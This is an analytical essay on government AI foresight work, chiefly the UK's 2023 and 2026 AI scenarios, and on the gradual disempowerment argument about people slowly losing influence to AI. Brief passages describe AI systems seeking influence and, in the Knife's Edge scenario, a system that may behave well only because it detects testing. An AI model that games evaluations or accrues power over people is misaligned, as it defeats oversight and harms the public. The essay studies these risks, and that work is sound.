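# Government foresight reports on AI futures and how they treat gradual societal change

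## What government foresight is and what counts as gradual change

Government foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. A minister who approves a power station or raises the pension age commits the country for decades without knowing what it will look like by then. Foresight staff therefore describe several futures and ask how well the decision would work in each. The UK, the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have all done this for artificial intelligence (AI), and in the United States the National Intelligence Council covered AI in its Global Trends reports. Sudden dangers such as cyberattacks are fairly easy to picture, but it is harder to picture how AI might change work, public institutions and people's say over both during years in which nothing dramatic happens.

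### What foresight units do

The UK's foresight unit, in the Government Office for Science, is a useful example because it has published so much about its own methods. The office's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* uses "futures" to mean systematic thinking about the future in general and "foresight" to mean applying particular tools to do it, though most people use the two words interchangeably.

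Besides writing reports, the unit's staff train officials, give expert advice and run a network for the heads of horizon scanning in other departments, according to the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2022* (2022). Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) reported that every Whitehall department did some, and that the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, had ultimate responsibility for it.

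Most readers of these reports are officials, many of whom know little about the subject. The Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) for both specialist and non-specialist policymakers, and wants departments to adopt it as a common baseline. A welfare official who takes the baseline on trust will plan for the changes it describes and probably for no others. The office warns that it is hard to prove afterwards whether such work changed any decisions.

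### Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters project past trends forward, often in high, middle and low versions. All three versions rest on the same model of how the economy (or the health service, or the climate) works. It is reasonable to rely on that model for two or three years, but over twenty it goes out of date. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for officials, therefore recommends other methods for long-range questions.

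A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, written alongside several others to test plans rather than to forecast. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its AI scenarios, and it distinguishes risk from uncertainty. An insurer deals with risk, because she can collect more data on house fires and work out the odds. Uncertainty is the situation of an official who wonders how AI will affect the civil service and can neither calculate the odds nor list every possible outcome.

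So the better criticisms of a scenario are that its parts contradict each other or that planners learn nothing new from it. Saying that it will probably never happen is a weak criticism.

The difference between forecasts and scenarios matters a lot for slow change. An employment forecaster may correctly project the share of adults in work ten years out while assuming that households will still live on wages and the state will still fund itself by taxing those wages. A scenario author can choose to let that arrangement change, though the standard method makes some choices easier than others.

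### How officials build and use scenarios

The work starts with a scoping question, and its wording affects which changes the team notices. A team that studies the future of the car will miss changes that a team studying the future of mobility would catch. The team also picks a time horizon, which is the last year it describes. The advice in the toolkit is to look at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. The office's AI scenarios of June 2026 run only to 2030. Over such a short period, authors can show a slow change starting but little of where it leads.

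The next step is scanning, in which each member of a group might write a one-page note every week on a new development and why it could matter. Ten people would then have about sixty notes after six weeks. Officials can add a Delphi exercise, in which a panel of perhaps 12 to 16 experts answers several rounds of questionnaires anonymously, so that the most senior member doesn't decide the outcome. The experts first suggest issues, then each picks the ten most important from the pooled list, and finally they score the issues that remain.

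The team extracts drivers from this material, which are forces, such as ageing or cheaper computing, that push the future in some direction. Workshop participants chart each driver by how much it matters to the policy and how certain its outcome is. The advice is to act now on drivers that matter and have fairly certain outcomes. Drivers that matter but have uncertain outcomes are called critical uncertainties, and only these are used to build scenarios.

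Under this sorting rule, a slow change can distinguish one future from another only if participants agree that its direction is uncertain. Ageing is slow, important and well measured, so it appears as background in every future. Trust in institutions also changes over years, but its direction can be treated as uncertain. For a project on how British society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its emissions, the Government Office for Science put social cohesion and trust in institutions on one axis, and growth and technological progress on the other, so trust helped distinguish the futures.

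Crossing two axes gives four futures. In the emissions project, these were Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society. Two axes cover only two uncertainties, however, and six uncertainties with two outcomes each would give 64 combinations. Authors who want to include more factors use morphological analysis, in which they list the possible outcomes of each factor and remove inconsistent combinations. The office used this method for its AI scenarios.

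The team then writes a narrative for each surviving combination, describing how people work, learn, shop and vote in that future. The narrative is sometimes written as a day in somebody's life or a page of invented headlines. The manual tells writers not to give the future they prefer the nicer name, and to watch for workshops that drift towards utopia or catastrophe, since most real futures will be mixed.

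Officials use the finished scenarios mainly for stress-testing, or checking how a policy would perform in each one. Participants split into one group per scenario. Each group imagines that its scenario has happened and decides whether the policy is robust, redundant, or in need of modification. A policy that works in every scenario can go ahead, while one that works in two out of four becomes a contingency plan or is redesigned. The Government Office for Science led such a workshop on environmental monitoring for the Environment Agency and the UK's environment department, using four scenarios about wireless networks. A session takes an hour and a half to two hours, and the office calls a single session "rough and ready".

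The UK's AI scenarios are policy-off, meaning they leave out any new action by the government that commissioned them. They are meant for stress-testing, and a scenario that already included a wise government response would leave nothing to test.

In backcasting, participants instead begin with a future they want and work backwards to the present, asking at each step what had to happen just before. They mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, and use the results to write an action plan. The method requires them to say what they want to keep or gain. This may be the harder part when change is slow, because people seldom list the things they take for granted.

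### Gradual change and sudden events

Acute risks, such as attacks and accidents, happen at an identifiable time, so a government can declare an emergency, follow a plan and later hold an inquiry. The UK government lists these in its National Risk Register. In July 2025 it added a companion on chronic risks, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks under seven themes. The government defines chronic risks as longer-term challenges that can erode the economy, community, way of life or national security. A chronic risk can also make an acute one more likely or worse, as climate change does with severe weather.

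Gradual change, in this sense, builds up through many steps, none of which would count as an emergency by itself. It can be fast. If AI systems spread through offices in four years, that would be quick compared with earlier technologies, but it would still be gradual because no single week would stand out as an event.

AI risk researchers had noticed this gap some time before. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every danger into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, or accident, where a system malfunctions. They argued that some of AI's effects fit neither category, such as its destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence. Suppose software helps one country find another's missile launchers. The software works as designed and nobody abuses it, yet both governments now have a reason to fire early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this perspective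 structural. Structural risk comes from how a technology changes incentives, for instance by creating a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or by making a contest look winner-take-all.

Writers disagree about how a gradual process ends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In one pathway it illustrates, mass unemployment leaves people unable to afford to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for an ending in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose their influence.

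People often delegate without losing anything that matters, so a test is needed to tell delegation from gradual loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses whether people keep realistic means of changing the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. For example, a minister who lets software decide benefit claims has delegated a task. But if twenty years later nobody can rewrite the criteria, overrule the results or pay claimants without the software, and nobody can ever restore those powers, the minister's successors have permanently lost control over benefits.

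### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for taking that ending seriously in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to AI, each reasonable on its own. It can happen without anyone seizing power or AI systems seeking it.

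Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. So far, institutions that neglected people too badly have suffered as a result. The researchers argue that if machines can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, and much of the pressure that kept them roughly in line with human interests will disappear.

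Suppose firms find that AI systems do clerical, legal and design work for less than people do. Each firm that switches is acting sensibly, since a firm that refuses loses customers to those that switched. As this labour displacement (the loss of human jobs or tasks to AI) spreads, total wage income falls. A government that used to get most of its revenue from workers now gets more of it from the owners of AI systems, so it loses less if workers strike, emigrate or are poorly educated. Elections continue, but the government has less everyday reason to keep citizens productive and content, and the companies that provide its revenue have a stronger claim on ministers' attention. If those companies ask for rules that make it easier to replace staff, the next round of displacement comes sooner.

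Culture is part of the same feedback loop. When AI systems produce most of what people read, watch and talk to, they influence what voters want and what seems normal, including how much to leave to machines. When people lose influence in one domain, they lose it faster in the others, and a government that watches only unemployment figures will see only a fraction of this loss.

The main published objection is that people would still own capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) grants that wages may vanish, but argues that AI advisers can invest on behalf of the people who own the companies and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax their earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money also decide what culture sells. The leading governments and AI companies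 are run by a few dozen individuals, who are few enough to strike a deal and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming.

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI (systems that do not pursue what people want) or end with power in the hands of a few humans. He thinks those two outcomes are about ten times more likely than one in which researchers solve the technical problem of alignment and everybody still loses power. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

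Defenders of the argument reply that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, but someone who lives on shares and transfers has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting that income. People can also keep formal title to something after losing control of it. British officials still collect customs in the King's name, but he has no say in how the money is spent. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost their powers through civil war and deposition and knew it was happening. On culture, defenders reply that consumers' tastes are not fixed, so whoever makes most of the culture influences what people will want next. When Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the ownership objection to David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, Duvenaud called it a great idea to try to set up such protections.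 He was describing protections that still have to be built, whereas the objection largely assumes they exist.

The two sides disagree mainly about competition. In a simple example, there are two rival teams of people and AI systems. One tells its AI to make the team as strong as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same order on condition that humans stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the second team will not, because the condition holds it back. Sceptics ask why both teams could not survive, and why a handful of governments and companies could not agree to keep the condition. Nobody has settled this, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, records disagreement about how serious the problem is and what anyone could do about it.

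Much of this disagreement doesn't matter to a government. Davidson himself finds the mechanism far more convincing as an explanation of how most people lose influence while a small group keeps it, and an elected government would presumably want warning of that too.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe declines without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies organise, strike, panic and vote governments out. People also react to what they expect, as depositors do when a rumour of insolvency breaks a sound bank, so fear of AI could cause upheaval before the technology does. This is a good criticism of anyone who presents the decline as likely. It is a weaker criticism of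 the decline as a scenario, since planners want to know what happens if resistance fails or comes late. Policy-off scenarios have a related gap, because they deliberately leave out policy responses that might slow the process and so cannot show that nothing would slow it.

### The five questions

Five questions bring out how a foresight report treats slow change.

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another, or is it only a detail? One way to check is to delete it from the narrative. If the scenario would still be recognisably the same future, the slow change was scenery.

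2. Does the report explain cause and effect? "Trust in government declines" gives an official nothing to work with. If the authors say that trust declines because claimants can no longer reach a person who can correct a mistake, the official knows where to step in. The foresight toolkit has a device for this, the futures wheel, on which participants write one change in the middle and draw its consequences outwards in rings, from the first year to as much as twenty years ahead.

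3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? Authors can give work, politics and culture a paragraph each and never connect them. The wage and tax example depends entirely on the connections. Following Jedlička, the links that slow a process down count here too.

4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? This is where the gradual disempowerment argument departs from older accounts of AI risk. A scenario in which influence shrinks only after a system escapes control belongs with those older accounts, however many years the escape takes. A scenario in which most citizens lose influence and a few owners keep it does qualify, even though Davidson would call it concentration of power.

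5. Does the report name signs to watch? If governments can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, they have to notice them emerging, and no explosion will tell them. Usable signs are things an official could measure every year, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often a caseworker overrules a recommendation from an AI system.

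## The UK scenarios written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit

The UK government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Officials wrote three documents for it, which are easy to mix up because the government keeps them on the same web page.

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) is the discussion paper for the summit itself. The government published it on 25 October, after eight outside experts had reviewed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. It covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and contains no scenarios.

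The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the other two. *Future risks of frontier AI*, its annex to the discussion paper, appeared the same month and includes short versions of five scenarios for 2030. It draws on desk research and conversations with over 50 experts between April and September 2023. The full scenarios are in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until 28 April 2025. GO-Science consulted over 70 experts for the two documents together. None of the three documents is government policy.

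### Handing decisions to AI step by step

The UK government's discussion paper describes two ways people could lose control of AI. People could hand over more and more important decisions and find it increasingly hard to take them back. AI systems could also actively seek influence, which would be easier if people had already given a lot of it away.

The case for worrying about handing control to AI starts with how organisations already behave. They keep using flawed systems because the systems are cheaper than people, or at least no worse. Examples include recommendation algorithms that increase viewing of extremist content and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients. As AI improves, the commercial reasons to use it grow, and users tend to trust it more than they should, partly because of automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests. The more an economy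 depends on AI, the more it costs to put people back in charge.

The UK government concluded that AI could end up steering society against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. People might see this happening and still struggle to stop it, as with climate change. A hypothetical port that lets software schedule its cranes, lorries and ships illustrates the difficulty. In the first year, the old planners could take over again if they had to. Ten years later, they have retired, the timetable leaves no time for people to plan by hand, and switching off the software would mean closing the port for a month.

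This is a good part of the gradual disempowerment argument, made more than a year before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs, but some of the connections are missing. The government discussed job losses in a separate section, mostly as a temporary disruption while workers move between jobs, and the market power of AI companies in another. It did not ask whether people whose work nobody needs would also find it harder to take back control. It also put the whole process under the heading of misaligned AI, so a reader could easily conclude that well-behaved systems would not cause it. It noted that many experts consider any loss of control very unlikely.

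The October annex is briefer. It lists irreversible overreliance on AI as one of eight kinds of future risk and one of three routes to catastrophe. On that route, people give AI control of critical systems, come to depend irreversibly on things they do not fully understand, and cannot contain the consequences when something fails. Dependence builds slowly, but the harm comes from a breakdown. The discussion paper makes the bolder claim that society can drift off course while every system keeps running.

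### How 27 uncertainties became five scenarios

GO-Science used desk research and expert workshops to draw up an initial list of 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and hard to predict. (The table in the report's PDF has 29.) They range from whether AI can improve itself to whether countries bring chip factories home. GO-Science then grouped the factors into five critical uncertainties and wrote two extreme outcomes for each.

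| Critical uncertainty | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; people oversee the systems | Early artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most mental tasks |
| Access | A few big companies own the systems and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers offer systems that anyone can adapt |
| Safety | Organisations use systems before fully evaluating them | Safety methods keep pace with new systems |
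| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life and business | AI is part of many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate differently | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. The office called this two-way split unrealistic but needed it to produce a manageable list.

The team then used morphological analysis, because judging 32 whole futures one by one would be slow and vague. They tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes and looked for pairs that made no sense together. With ten pairs of axes and four ways to combine the ends of each, there were 40 pairs of outcomes to check. Each pair occurs in eight of the 32 futures, so deciding that open access could never go with high safety, for example, would have removed a quarter of them.

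This step left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them, and the team chose five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. The report does not list the 19 combinations that failed the test or the eight dropped after the vote, so the filtering is hard to check. It does give the pairs that experts found most coherent, with their reasons. The experts expected high capability to go with controlled access, because big firms can pay for the computing power, and with low safety, because safety work tends to lag behind. They also expected wide use to go with controlled access, because large companies are better at getting people to adopt a product.

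After settling on five scenarios, the office scored each one on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high) instead of using only the two extremes. A 5 for access means that access is open.

| Scenario | Capability | Use | Access | Safety | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| AI 'Wild West' | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
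| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The first row shows that a combination could pass the filter if it was possible, even if experts expected a different one. Experts thought that very capable AI would most naturally belong to big companies, yet Unpredictable Advanced AI combines top capability with open access. The narrative explains this with a shortage of advanced chips, which pushes open-source developers towards designs that need less computing power, and one of those designs turns out to be the breakthrough.

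### What the scores leave out

Global cooperation scores no higher than 3 in any scenario. No scenario combines low capability (1 or 2) with wide use (4 or 5), so none describes a future where mediocre AI changes society simply by being everywhere. In such a future, every council, landlord and employer might answer letters with a cheap, error-prone system, and few people would be able to reach a human being.

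The second gap, the lack of a scenario with low capability and wide use, is weak evidence of intent. Eight of the original 32 combinations have both features, and five scenarios drawn at random from the 32 would miss all eight about one time in five. The published list of coherent pairs doesn't rule out this pairing, though experts did link low capability to open access, and open access to low use, which may have counted against it indirectly. Whatever the reason, an official who tests a policy against all five scenarios never has to consider that future, and may conclude that AI has to become impressive before it matters.

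GO-Science recommends stronger international collaboration as a step that would help in every scenario, and calls this a consistent theme of the set. But none of the scenarios scores high on cooperation, so they can't show how much it would help. The recommendation may well be right, but it rests on the judgement of the experts who advised GO-Science. The low scores are not a forecast that countries will fail to cooperate.

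A less visible problem is the definition of wide use. At the high end of that axis, AI is part of daily life, businesses tell people when they are using it, government asks for the public's views, and people feel positive about the technology. At the low end, AI is less common, companies are opaque about it, and nobody consults the public. Neither end describes a future in which AI is everywhere but mostly hidden and beyond public influence, although a slow loss of influence would look roughly like that. Such a future is plausible, since the office cites an official survey in which only 17% of adults said they could often or always recognise when they were using AI.

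### The five futures

Unpredictable Advanced AI is the most sudden of the scenarios. AI improves steadily until the late 2020s, when open-source developers link several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. Big companies need a few weeks to catch up, long enough for attackers to do serious damage. By 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing bioweapons with the new tools, while academics have used them to make vaccines. A skills gap also widens gradually as start-ups with expert staff pull ahead of larger, more cautious organisations, but the scenario would be much the same without this change.

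In AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI mostly does what its operators expect. Inflation lasts longer than people had hoped, labour stays expensive compared with AI, and firms replace staff, above all in IT, accounting and transport. Unemployment and poverty rise, wages fall, and a new class of "AI managers" does well. People protest and strike, but strikes achieve little where most of the work is already automated. GO-Science covers this in half a sentence, but it deserved more because workers are losing a means of pressure when they need it.

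The office is more optimistic about public finances and lists higher tax revenues from economic growth among the opportunities of this scenario. Revenues could rise, but if wages shrink, the money has to come from taxes on profits or spending, and the narrative doesn't explain how. The UK government had at least asked in the October annex whether the tax system should respond to the gains from automation.

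AI 'Wild West' has many suppliers of moderately capable AI, some of them in authoritarian states. Criminals clone voices and faces, and the authorities cannot keep up with the volume of fraud. Automation costs some programmers their jobs, but new digital businesses partly offset the loss. The scenario is mostly about crime and gives about a sentence to each of its slow changes, which are mainly cultural and political. People worry that reliance on AI assistants is making users less creative. More citizens disengage from democratic processes, and schools struggle to teach children who no longer know what counts as a fact.

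Dependence is strongest in the scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". A large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. AI is already widespread by then, because life has been getting better. Most people are happy to have AI assistants, some employers have shortened the working week, and few jobs have been lost overall. But evaluators can't tell whether the new system is safe or only behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. GO-Science asks how anyone could pause a system that people depend on, and what would happen if people had lost the skills they would need without it. It also notes that whoever controls the system would have enormous power.

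This scenario gives the best account of dependence in the set, because people welcome every step and each step makes it harder to go back. But it ends just before a possible catastrophe, and the gradual change serves mainly to make a sudden change more consequential.

In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than most people expected. Investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing, old IT systems and a lack of skills keep firms from using existing AI, and most jobs stay as they are. By 2030 better AI is returning to ordinary software, but with little publicity because the public has lost enthusiasm for it. Less attention means less scrutiny, which the office says could worsen online addiction and polarisation. These few lines are the closest the set comes to describing modest AI that changes society by spreading.

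For each scenario, the office also set out how far different groups would adopt frontier AI by 2030. It derived these levels from the narratives, without separate data. Public-sector adoption is low in three scenarios and medium-low in the other two, including Knife's Edge, where large companies and skilled workers use AI heavily. The state is not a heavy user of frontier AI in any of the five, so the scenarios don't show what would happen to citizens once benefit claims or tax assessments depended on it.

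Some of the most relevant ideas appear outside the scenarios, among ten "wildcards" that GO-Science considers possible but unlikely by 2030. In "Technocratic societies", AI replaces many jobs, states come to rely on it, and technology companies gain at least as much influence over world events as governments have. In "Social dilution", people meet their social needs through AI and cooperate less with each other. GO-Science suggests using wildcards as shocks to test plans against. But these two would build up over years and wouldn't feel like shocks to the people living through them, so workshop participants who treat them as sudden events will probably look for the wrong response.

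### Why there is no new policy and no benign future

GO-Science left any new UK policy on AI and any largely benign future out of its scenarios. It explains the two decisions together, but they have different merits.

The policy-off rule keeps the scenarios usable for stress-testing, but it ignores how governments react. The office concedes that it is implausible for the UK to do nothing before 2030, which fits poorly with its own principle that every scenario should feel as if it could happen. The problem is greater when change is slow, because governments have more time to react. Ministers who watched unemployment climb for several years would try retraining schemes or new taxes, and even a clumsy response would alter the outcome.

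Still, users who know the rule can treat each scenario as a baseline and add the likely responses in the workshop. The risk is that some readers will mistake the narratives for forecasts.

Excluding new policy also makes the scenarios poorly suited to exploring how the state itself hands decisions to AI, because a ministry's decision to automate is a policy. This may partly explain why public-sector adoption stays so low, although for AI Disrupts the Workforce the office gives a different reason, that stronger trade unions limit the replacement of staff. The scenarios don't exclude new policy entirely. The rule covers only the UK, and other countries change their regulations in AI Disrupts the Workforce. Somebody must also have agreed the set of checks that the system has passed in Knife's Edge.

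The case for leaving out benign futures is that most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy. If they were right, a scenario without policy can't turn out well. The office also wanted scenarios that made officials uncomfortable.

Although some of the experts the office consulted found the events of Knife's Edge implausible by 2030, it kept the scenario because others thought it worth planning for. It should have treated a lucky future the same way, since the experts were not unanimous about that either. Without one, strict controls on AI tend to look sensible across the set, because no scenario shows them mainly delaying medical treatments and holding back wages. AI Disappoints corrects this a little, because in that scenario the problem is that firms use too little AI.

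Gradual change is another reason to include a pleasant future, because people give up influence most readily when things are going well. A country with rising incomes and excellent services, where citizens have slowly lost the ability to overrule the systems that provide them, would look benign on most measures and would be well worth testing policies against. The office did write a short vision of a positive AI future, with higher productivity, personalised public services and more free time, and suggested using it as inspiration for backcasting. However, the vision only lists benefits, so it can't be used to stress-test a plan. The policy-off rule is defensible given the scenarios' purpose, but excluding benign futures made them less useful for that purpose.

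Haste probably contributed too. GO-Science acknowledged that it developed the scenarios quickly for the summit and may have missed evidence or perspectives. It also warned that parts might soon be out of date, and published a revised set in June 2026.

### What members of the public thought

The office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, hired the research company Thinks to find out how people outside government would react to the five futures. Thinks brought together 32 people in three locations. They had varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each attended two workshops. In the first, held in person, they considered the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each scenario, and then revisited their priorities. In the second, held online, they reviewed the main risks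 and opportunities and discussed who should do what.

Participants generally agreed that safety came first. They saw the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, including the backlash, as inevitable, though a few put it down to teething problems. It also puzzled them, because they couldn't see how an economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend, and the scenario doesn't explain this. Several of their other worries were also about slow change. They feared that relying on AI would make people lazy and erode their social skills, and that nobody would remember how to do certain tasks if it failed. The scenario AI 'Wild West' made them feel powerless over how companies and governments develop the technology.

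Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. One liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Participants saw responsibility as lying mainly with government. They supported using taxes to pay for retraining and preventing companies from making employees redundant.

Thirty-two people can't represent the country, and GO-Science says the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The material also pushed the discussion toward caution, since all five scenarios described troubled futures, though facilitators reminded participants that this was a design choice. GO-Science adds that participants had voiced more concern than excitement even before seeing the scenarios, so the scenarios do not fully explain their caution. At the least, people without specialist knowledge had no trouble imagining dependence and lost skills, which the narratives mostly mention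 in passing.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Does slow change distinguish one scenario from another? In one case it clearly does. Take the job losses out of AI Disrupts the Workforce and no scenario remains. In Knife's Edge, dependence matters a great deal, but the arrival of a supposed AGI defines the future. Elsewhere slow change is scenery, partly by design. GO-Science treated the spread of AI through everyday services as a fairly certain driver, present to some extent in the background of all five, and did the same with the lead of a few companies.

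2. Does the report explain cause and effect? For jobs it does, through the relative prices of labour and AI and the shortage of data centres that steers developers towards specialised systems. For dependence, the better explanation is in the discussion paper, where the UK government described why the cost of restoring human control rises. The disengagement from democracy in AI 'Wild West' comes with hardly any explanation.

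3. Do changes in one domain drive changes in another? Sometimes. Lost jobs weaken social cohesion, and the protests that follow disrupt the economy. Disinformation lowers trust in institutions, which makes it harder for the authorities to control disinformation. Some links slow things down, as when disappointed investors withdraw and AI progress slows further. No link runs from work to political power, however. Nobody in these futures loses influence because the state has stopped needing their labour or their taxes.

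4. Can people lose influence without an attack, an accident or a disobedient AI? Yes, in fragments. Strikers in automated industries lose their leverage although the technology works as intended, and in Knife's Edge a few companies hold great power over a largely contented population. The fullest example is Technocratic societies, which is only a wildcard.

5. Does the report name signs to watch? It has no list of indicators. Each narrative includes "key turning points in 2025", and a few of these would make usable signs, such as the cost of labour relative to AI, or whether firms that use AI to support their staff outperform those that replace them. Most are events, like a chip shortage or a financial crisis after AI products arrive late. By the time the government published the full report, almost a third of 2025 had already passed.

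## The revised UK scenarios of June 2026

The Government Office for Science replaced the first UK scenarios on 15 June 2026, less than fourteen months after they became public. It produced the new set with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both sets end in 2030, so the new one covers about four years, compared with more than six for the old one.

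Gradual change plays a much bigger part in the revised scenarios than in the originals. Job losses now help distinguish the scenarios from one another, and in one scenario people gradually lose influence over decisions even though the AI systems follow instructions.

### What changed and why

The Government Office for Science revised its scenarios because developments in AI had overtaken the earlier set. It cites figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can finish on its own about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office warns that software tasks are unusually tidy and that the figures don't show how fast AI will take on messier work. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that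 had cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and US policy shifted from safety towards growth.

In 2023 the office had treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. After comments from peer reviewers, it made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty, because wide use of AI doesn't always mean many job losses, and limited use doesn't always mean few. For example, a hospital could give every doctor an AI assistant without dismissing anyone, while a call centre with one AI system might dismiss nearly all its staff.

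The office also revised the scale for use, which it now calls "adoption". The old scale tied wide use to public approval, so it had no place for a country that used AI heavily but was unhappy with it. The new scale measures how deeply AI is embedded in daily life and the economy, and how much access and autonomy people give it. The office also renamed the safety scale "security" and moved limits on computing power and data from ownership to capability.

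The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, the scenario with a sudden open-source breakthrough, into Take-Off. It added Augmented Growth in its place, in which the economy booms and most people keep their jobs. The office wanted a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and the change addresses the main complaint about the first set, which had no largely benign future.

The office kept the policy-off rule when it added this, though, and the two don't fit together well. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance includes the UK, so the UK must have agreed to those standards.

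The scenarios are based on entirely new evidence. Thirteen departments and government bodies took part in workshops, and the outside reviewers and advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. Strangely, the list of participants doesn't include the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs jobcentres and pays unemployment benefits, even though labour displacement is one of the project's main concerns.

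### Scores and pairs

The office scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties. The scores appear in the narrative headings, and some differ by a point from those in the charts and an annex.

| Scenario | Closest scenario of 2023 | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
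| Open Frontier | AI 'Wild West' | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a bad outcome. A 5 for labour displacement, for example, means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them. The ends of each scale are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for adoption means that a great many people use AI.

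Some scores differ greatly from those of the 2023 predecessors. Transformation Economy scores 5 for adoption, up from 3 in AI Disrupts the Workforce, because mass job losses require many firms to use the technology. Take-Off scores 1 for security, whereas Knife's Edge scored 4 for safety. The old score was hard to reconcile with a scenario about a system that nobody could show to be safe.

The scenarios use three trajectories for AI capability. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the third, it beats experts at virtually all of them. Two scenarios share the first trajectory and two share the second. This is the best feature of the new design because the technology is nearly the same within each pair, so a reader can look for what else makes the futures differ.

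The set also fills one gap in the 2023 set and partly fills another. Cooperation, which never rose above 3 in 2023, reaches 5 in Augmented Growth. Open Frontier combines the lowest capability with middling adoption, which is closer than any 2023 scenario to a future where unremarkable AI changes society by spreading. No scenario yet combines low capability with adoption of 4 or 5.

### If AI progress slows

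In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power is scarce, current designs reach their limits and there is too little good data on specialised work. Investors lose confidence and many start-ups collapse. AI writes nearly all software by 2030 but still needs occasional human intervention. Worries about liability and reliability keep many organisations from giving it much autonomy, and populist parties campaign against AI. Job losses remain mostly limited to junior roles, sometimes occurring only through reduced hiring, and people who have to change career often take large pay cuts.

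Private life has changed a good deal in this scenario. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and have become less resilient and less interested in forming human relationships. According to the Government Office for Science's review of evidence, this could happen because developers tune companions to please their users, so people who spend a lot of time with them may get less practice at tolerance, empathy and settling arguments. Hostile states also send AI agents to talk persuasively with voters online, and trust in elections gradually declines.

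Young people also rely on AI companions in Take-Off, which is at the opposite end of the capability scale. So the office apparently doesn't think this change needs better AI, or even high adoption as it defines the term. Its adoption score is mostly about the economy and how much autonomy AI gets, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night barely raises it.

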